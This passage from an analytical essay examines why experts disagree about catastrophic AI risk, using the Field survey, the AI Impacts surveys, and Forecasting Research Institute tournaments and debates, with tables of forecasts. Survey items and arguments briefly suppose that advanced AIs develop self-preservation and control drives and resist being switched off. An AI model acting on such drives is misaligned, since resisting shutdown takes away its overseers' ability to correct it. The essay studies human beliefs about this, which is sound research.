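| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
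| 5. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

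People who agreed with statement 4 also tended to agree with 5 and 6 and to want AGI sooner. Field calls this cluster the "AI as a controllable tool" worldview. Statements 7 and 9 are central to the other cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field says that people with this second view see future AIs as more like species than tools, though none of the nine statements mentions species.

### Whether the picture explains the worry

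The tool cluster cannot explain why some experts think the risks are overstated, because that belief is one of the three that define it. Without statement 5, the remaining finding is that experts who think the risks are overstated also tend to think that AI will have no goals or that people can switch it off. We would expect this of anyone with consistent opinions. The correlation fits the framing explanation, but it fits equally well if people first judge the off switch to be reliable and then describe AI as a tool.

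The same correlations between statements would appear if experts were spread evenly from unworried to very worried, so they don't show that experts fall into two camps either. Any such camps must overlap a good deal. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, for example, could consistently think it well worth researchers' attention and find Yampolskiy's near-certainty absurd.

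The group averages fit the framing explanation rather badly. The safety researchers and the academics differ by about half a point or less on statements 4 and 7, which come closest to addressing what kind of thing AI will be. They differ more on the off switch (1.6 points), whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.3) and whether existing methods can produce it (1.2). Those are causal beliefs, which evidence could in principle settle. But the safety researchers' averages come from only seven people, so one person answering one step higher would have raised an average by 0.14.

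Field also treats a preference for short timelines as part of the tool worldview. Respondents said when people *should* build AGI (never, eventually, soon or as fast as possible), not when they expected it to arrive. Those who chose "soon" rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, and those who chose "never" rated it 1.8. Anyone who trusts the off switch has less reason to wait, so this preference is mostly another measure of the same worry.

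Field did not ask respondents for a probability. Two people who both "strongly agree" that researchers should be concerned might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 60%, so their answers would not show the difference that needs explaining.

### Whether knowledge explains it

Field infers that skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The more familiar respondents were with the term "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

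A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. The sample also includes a handful of safety researchers, and people in that job tend to know the vocabulary and to be worried. A rough calculation suggests that if all of them knew the term well, they could produce most of the correlation by themselves. The 15% is also uncertain because it represents about four people.

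Field misstates the paper's most striking figure in the abstract. In the results, 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of the term or had *only* heard of it, so at least 37% knew a little about it or more, and the share who had heard of it must be higher. Experts can also know the idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what the term means.

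The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers a larger test of the same explanation. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who led the survey, reports that those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If low estimates came mainly from ignorance, the two groups should be much further apart.

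Skeptics can also attribute the disagreement to ignorance among the people who are worried. In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers AI Impacts asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Field found that the safety researchers knew slightly less than their colleagues about some technical topics in machine learning. Each side knows its own literature better, so it can easily attribute the disagreement to what the other has not read.

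Field's experiment bears on this more directly. Between the two rounds of statements, software assigned each person one of four short passages at random:

- an essay by Stuart Russell explaining why alignment is hard
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI
- a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

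Readers found Russell the most convincing. They were slightly more worried on average after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no passage clearly had a larger effect than the others.

Field takes this resistance as a sign of robust worldviews. It is also some evidence against the claim that skeptics mostly lack information, since their views hardly changed when they were given some. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Few people change their minds about anything in five minutes, either. The passages also supplied arguments rather than a new comparison for AI, so the result is little evidence for or against the framing explanation.

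Some of the written comments suggest a disagreement about method. One reader objected that nobody "with a scientific brain" would extrapolate from a trend on a graph. Field connects such differences to AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach and a philosophical one. The engineering approach starts from the failures of existing systems, while the philosophical approach reasons about very advanced systems even when details are missing. A preference for one or the other is part of a person's worldview.

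### The same future in different words

AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the results from 2022, with 738 respondents, and 2023, with 2,778. AI Impacts asked about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

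| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In all three surveys, experts expected machines to be able to do every occupation at least about seventy years after they could do every task. Yet occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

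Grace and her colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, people had already estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have ignored the instruction to estimate when automation would be feasible and instead estimated when employers would adopt the machines. The physical-work explanation looks doubtful as the main reason, because when respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most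 common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

Psychologists would call this a framing effect, meaning only that the wording changed the answers. The wording may also have changed how respondents pictured AI. They may have read "every task" and imagined what a machine could do in a laboratory, but read "every occupation" and imagined hospitals and offices. This is close to the difference between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion. If so, a change of picture can move a timeline by seventy years without any new information, but AI Impacts did not ask respondents what they were imagining.

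The survey also compared two ways of asking about the same milestones, and the results are a reason not to read too much into the gap between tasks and occupations. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, while the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For machines doing all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second, though neither format suggests a different kind of AI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks roughly quadrupled the wait, from 24 years to 93, and some of that increase could also come from how the question was asked.

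The wording of questions mattered less for estimates of extinction risk. In 2023, each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly all respondents also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of machines able to do all tasks would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What people estimated | Median | Gave at least 10% |
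|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human-level AI, once built, turns out extremely badly | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. People often find an outcome more probable once someone names a way for it to happen. That effect may not be present here, because the difference between 51% and 47% could be due to chance, and when people answer in round numbers, a small shift in their answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

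These results are also a test of the verbal explanation. In the last row, everyone read the same words and assumed that human-level AI would exist, yet 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5% while 38% put it at 10% or more. Most of the disagreement remained even though the wording was fixed. But "extremely bad" is still vague, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents were thinking of disasters other than extinction.

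Wording can have a much larger effect on people who rarely work with probabilities. Another group of researchers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in the same form. Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to an ordinary question. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a far smaller number, since someone rounding 0.0001% to a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%.

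### Who answers, and how well they forecast

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part, and critics suspect they were not typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions because many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that human-level AI will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received money from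 funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. Of the four questions that mentioned extinction, only the one about long-run effects assumed human-level AI, and it had the smallest share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more. Seniority made little difference to the answers. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, and its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but no risks, so few people can have signed up to warn about them. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were underrepresented and gave higher risk estimates than the rest, so correcting for that would raise the overall estimates slightly.

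Mitchell's point about the conferences is harder to answer. AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023 and found similar opinions in the new ones, but all six publish mainly technical work. Researchers who study AI's present harms might well give different estimates, and they are also the people most likely to see AI as an instrument of those who own it. About 15% of those who opened the survey left before answering anything, as Dietterich did, and the good completion rate does little to make up for their missing answers.

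Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast poorly. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years, or by around 2050. OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the prize problems, came more than two decades sooner. Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. Only 10% thought their view on the timing of human-level AI differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's, though individual forecasts ranged over many decades.

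### Evidence about causes

AI Impacts assigned its question wordings at random, so it can conclude that the wording caused the differences between groups. Field can show only that certain beliefs occur together. Seeing AI as a tool may make people less worried, people who are less worried may be more inclined to see AI as a tool, or something else may cause both. Where people come from could be one such cause. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those with degrees from North America, although both groups publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers.

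Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for machines doing all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Over the same period, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. These estimates should have risen if beliefs about pace were driving beliefs about danger. Perhaps researchers came to expect AI sooner but also became more confident that people could control it. But the two surveys reached mostly different people, and the averages don't show whether any individual's estimate changed. A panel that questions the same forecasters every month, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, can track such changes better.

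Newer surveys have not filled the gap. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and announced in October 2025 that results were "coming soon", but its blog still listed none in May 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to compare directly, and both concern preferences, which don't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher could favor a slowdown because they put the chance of extinction at 50%, or because they put it at 2% and are strongly averse to risking everyone's lives.

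Testing whether a person's picture of AI changes their risk estimate would require randomly assigning people different pictures, keeping the facts the same, and asking everyone for a probability. Field randomly assigned what participants read but asked only how much they agreed with statements. AI Impacts asked for probabilities but varied only the wording of its questions.

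## The 2022 forecasting tournament with persuasion stages

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defended their estimates to people who disagreed, which respondents to the AI Impacts surveys never had to do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers were to wipe out humanity or kill a large part of it, and offered prizes for arguments that helped others forecast. If ignorance or misunderstanding were the main reason people's estimates differ, months of argument should have brought the estimates closer together.

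### Who took part and what they did

Eighty-nine participants were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate short-range predictions over a year or two on topics such as elections, gold prices and protests. The other 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said the institute chose the experts from about 500 applicants. He called them a convenience sample because they were willing to give four months to the project.

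The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

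Participants also wrote more than five million words giving their reasons. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The organizers had spent about six months on definitions. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Differences in wording therefore can't explain much of the disagreement that follows.

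In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the 2022 recruitment notice, the organizers asked for explanations that would "persuade others to change their views". Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The organizers also set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who thinks an event is 10% likely expects a score of 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.098 for saying 1%.

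### Scoring a question about 2100

A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, and nobody could collect it if humanity had gone extinct. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. They asked participants for their own estimates and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say, then rewarded them for accurate predictions. If you trust a group to come close to the truth, your best guess at its answer should be roughly your best guess at the truth. The method fails if you don't trust the group. Karger pointed out that someone predicting a random New Yorker's answer might sensibly say 50%, whatever the question.

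In a separate test, Karger and his colleagues gave 1,500 members of the public questions whose answers would soon be known. They paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and offered a third no reward. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

This is encouraging for questions where people have no firm views, but less so for AI risk. An expert who puts extinction at 20%, and knows that superforecasters put it near 0.4%, earns most by predicting 0.4% for them and keeping 20% as their own estimate. The payment gives people a reason to understand the other side, but not to agree with it. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivized, but the headline figures are people's own estimates, which were not rewarded in this way.

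The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. According to Hadshar, the median was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters, it was 0.088% for the top fifth and 0.38% for all superforecasters. If skill at this task carries over to long-range forecasting, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters' advantage over experts at this task also came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' forecasts.

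### The forecasts before and after the arguments

The table gives the final medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

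The experts from all fields together gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. For catastrophe from any cause, they gave 20% and 9%. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public online, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. That was between the AI extinction estimates of the two groups that had worked on the question for months.

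Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap later shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio between the medians fell from 12 to about 8. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters ended up further from the experts' original position than when they started.

Persuasion may not explain even this modest convergence. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger said that news about AI safety might also have reassured the experts. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful for people who had been arguing in teams.

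Forecasters also disagreed within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some superforecasters answered zero. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between 0.1% and near certainty, and their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 experts on general long-run risks agreed most closely, but their estimates for 2100 still differed by a factor of ten or more. An eightfold difference between medians is much smaller than these ranges, so a full explanation has to account for disagreement within groups as well as between the two groups.

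### Similar expectations for AI, different expectations for humanity

The two groups disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do. The table shows final medians for several questions that Karger discussed.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| When will advanced AI, defined by a list of abilities, exist? | 2060 | 2046 |
| When will AI have written three *New York Times* bestsellers? | 2050 | 2038 |
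| How much will the most expensive AI training run have cost by 2024? | $35 million | $65 million |
| Will world output grow more than 15% in some year before 2100? | 2–3% | 25% |

The organizers also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-term questions on which the two groups' median forecasts differed much. The framing explanation predicts this near-term agreement.

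But other explanations predict it too. Karger observed that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line, so people with very different theories of AI could make similar forecasts for 2024. The experts also thought explosive economic growth about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did, roughly the same ratio as for extinction, although growth by itself harms nobody. This suggests that the groups disagree about how AI's abilities will affect the world, which is also the subject of the dispute between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor.

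The teams' written arguments suggest the same thing. Less worried participants expected progress to slow, thought alignment would be easier and trusted people not to deploy dangerous systems. They also doubted that an AI could, or would bother to, kill millions of people in remote places. Some argued that AI would have no ill intent, which is close to the picture of AI as a tool, but this was one argument among many. However, the organizers' assistants were summarizing an enormous amount of text, and how often an argument appeared doesn't show how much it affected anyone's forecast.

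The framing explanation fits the nuclear forecasts less well. Experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%. The ratio for AI is nearly the same, but differences in how people picture AI can hardly explain the nuclear gap. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Karger suggested that they see the world as fragile, which would be a difference in general worldview rather than in views about AI. Some may instead have expected AI to make nuclear war and engineered diseases more likely.

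After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI, roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labor, would arrive by 2070, to test how much timelines mattered. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with an earlier 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. But the new question did not require AI to be the cause. For extinction from any cause, the earlier estimates were also 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all experts. The increases may therefore come from the broader question rather than the AGI assumption.

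By 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, only a little over a factor of two apart. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about when disaster would happen, though this comparison is also uncertain because the outcome is broader.

### Why they did not persuade each other

Alexander, Pinker's opponent in the dispute over intelligence, thought the discussion had been too shallow. He wrote in July 2023 that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing many other questions. He suspected that even some of the AI experts worked on things like robot arms. One participant recalled a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world, and said only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another had the opposite complaint, that the people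 worried about AI had a superficial knowledge of machine learning.

Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. Some impressed him, but he compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were one person's opinion. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which suggests that shallow discussion was not the main obstacle to persuasion. Karger added that critics can always say participants needed more time. The institute took up that objection in a 2023 project in which two opposed groups focused only on AI.

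Selection could explain why the experts started out more worried. In the year before the tournament, 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People may well have chosen to work on existential risk because they already thought the danger was high, and their livelihoods may now depend on that work.

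Selection may also have worked the other way. Karger said some very worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the dangers weren't real. The superforecasters who took part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The AI experts' 3% is also not far from the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys of conference authors, although those surveys asked about a broader outcome. Even if selection fully explains people's starting positions, it doesn't explain why they kept them after hearing the other side.

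Superforecasters and experts might disagree because they use base rates differently. Superforecasters usually begin with the outside view, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count. For natural causes such as asteroids, where there is a long geological record, the two groups gave almost identical estimates of about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts do not simply prefer large numbers. Superforecasters can take this result as evidence that experts exaggerate risks when there is no record to check them against, while experts can take it as evidence that superforecasters underestimate those same risks.

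Some of the estimates may also reflect difficulty with small probabilities. In this project, members of the public put extinction from AI at 2%, then lowered it to 1 in 30 million after seeing examples of rare events. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have cited this drop. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". Nobody ran the exercise with the superforecasters or the experts, who are more used to probabilities but might still have moved by a factor of ten.

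Weak incentives are a more ordinary explanation. Participants had been forecasting for months by the time the teams merged. One said that several had lost motivation by then, and wondered whether loyalty to the original teams had made people stubborn. Participants argued in written threads instead of conversations, and nobody required them to post. The prizes rewarded arguments that teammates found useful, and teammates may prefer arguments they already agree with. Above all, nobody stood to lose money or reputation for being wrong about 2100.

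In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views once the threat of "embarrassing accuracy feedback" recedes. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long range and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is fairly good evidence of bias, since it can be checked against other participants' answers. The pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous around 2050 should also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

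### What the near-term results revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) shows that both groups had seriously underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

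| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress then continued past the forecasts. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad.

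The experts were clearly less wrong. Dividing their probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. This overstates the evidence, because rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3. That is a reason to give the experts somewhat more weight on timelines, but the results are weak evidence about whether advanced AI would kill people.

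The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on questions about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both clean technology and AI, but they were more accurate only in AI.

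Across all resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. All the groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

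Forecasters can do better on AI over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results with predictions from a later survey. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a test of computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. But they were predicting only about a year ahead, while forecasters in the tournament, which began before ChatGPT existed, were predicting two or three years ahead.

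The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Worried and unworried participants had made similar short-range forecasts, so accuracy on those questions could hardly have distinguished the two groups. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have proved little about extinction, because, as *Is it so much to ask* notes, nobody has good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

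Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while warning that its forecasts may be wrong. Rodriguez told Karger that Clancy's results changed considerably depending on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'. Karger recommended running such analyses with both sets and treating any conclusion that depends on the choice as uncertain.

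More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been less wrong about the pace of AI, but this will support their higher estimate of extinction risk only to the extent that the estimate depended on that pace.

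## The adversarial collaboration between skeptics and the concerned

In response to the complaint that its tournament had been too shallow, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project about AI alone. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it fairly likely, and had them argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In such a collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

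The journal *Risk Analysis* published a 17-page version in December 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, which suits the results better than the "potential and pitfalls" in the 2024 report's subtitle.

### Who took part and how far they moved

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The institute found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and several had good public records as short-range forecasters.

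Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people would be alive or the world economy would produce less than $1 trillion a year.

The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours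 on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The ratio between the odds implied by the two groups' medians fell from 333 to about 208, but persuasion seems to explain little of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

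Some of the gap comes from the strict definition of catastrophe. Participants also estimated the chance of a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The groups were still far apart, and the gap in percentage points was larger than for existential catastrophe, but the estimates differed by a factor of 32 rather than well over a hundred. So some skeptics could imagine AI killing billions of people but not nearly everyone.

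The label "skeptic" can be misleading, because many in that group thought the risk was unacceptably high. One said that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

The project's first hypothesis was that people disagree about AI risk because they haven't engaged properly with the other side's arguments. In the closing survey, participants listed what they thought were the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. The concerned participants could explain that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for the risk is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The skeptics could explain that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and that competition makes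 developers careless. One skeptic, apparently writing in the other side's voice, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed, however, that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. This omission matters because the choice of default outcome can determine the estimate. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The chance of extinction is then about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is only about 33%. Both calculations are correct, but they assume different things about what will happen if nothing special intervenes.

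The concerned participants' list also had no separate entry for the skeptics' view that AI will not be dangerous enough by 2100, although a few concerned participants mentioned delays in bringing AI into the economy. The long-range forecasts suggest that timing was one of the skeptics' most important reasons.

The project was a better test of whether the skeptics lacked information than of whether the concerned group did. Only the skeptics received the extra reading and expert sessions, and the typical skeptic put in more than twice as many hours as the typical concerned participant. The skeptics' estimates still barely changed, which counts against Alexander's suggestion that tournament forecasters had not had time to absorb the arguments. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

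A person can also summarize an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some on each side still felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore describe their evidence against the first hypothesis as moderate.

### How much one event could change

The second hypothesis was that the groups disagree because they expect different things to happen in the next few years. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the best of these into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and gave participants about an hour for each of four other questions. For every question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and then the chance of existential catastrophe if it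 was. The organizers calculated each participant's estimate of catastrophe if the answer was no, using the rule that a person's current estimate must equal the average of their estimates under the two answers, weighted by the probability of each answer.

They then measured the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. In their figures, it is the expected fall in uncertainty, where

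uncertainty = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

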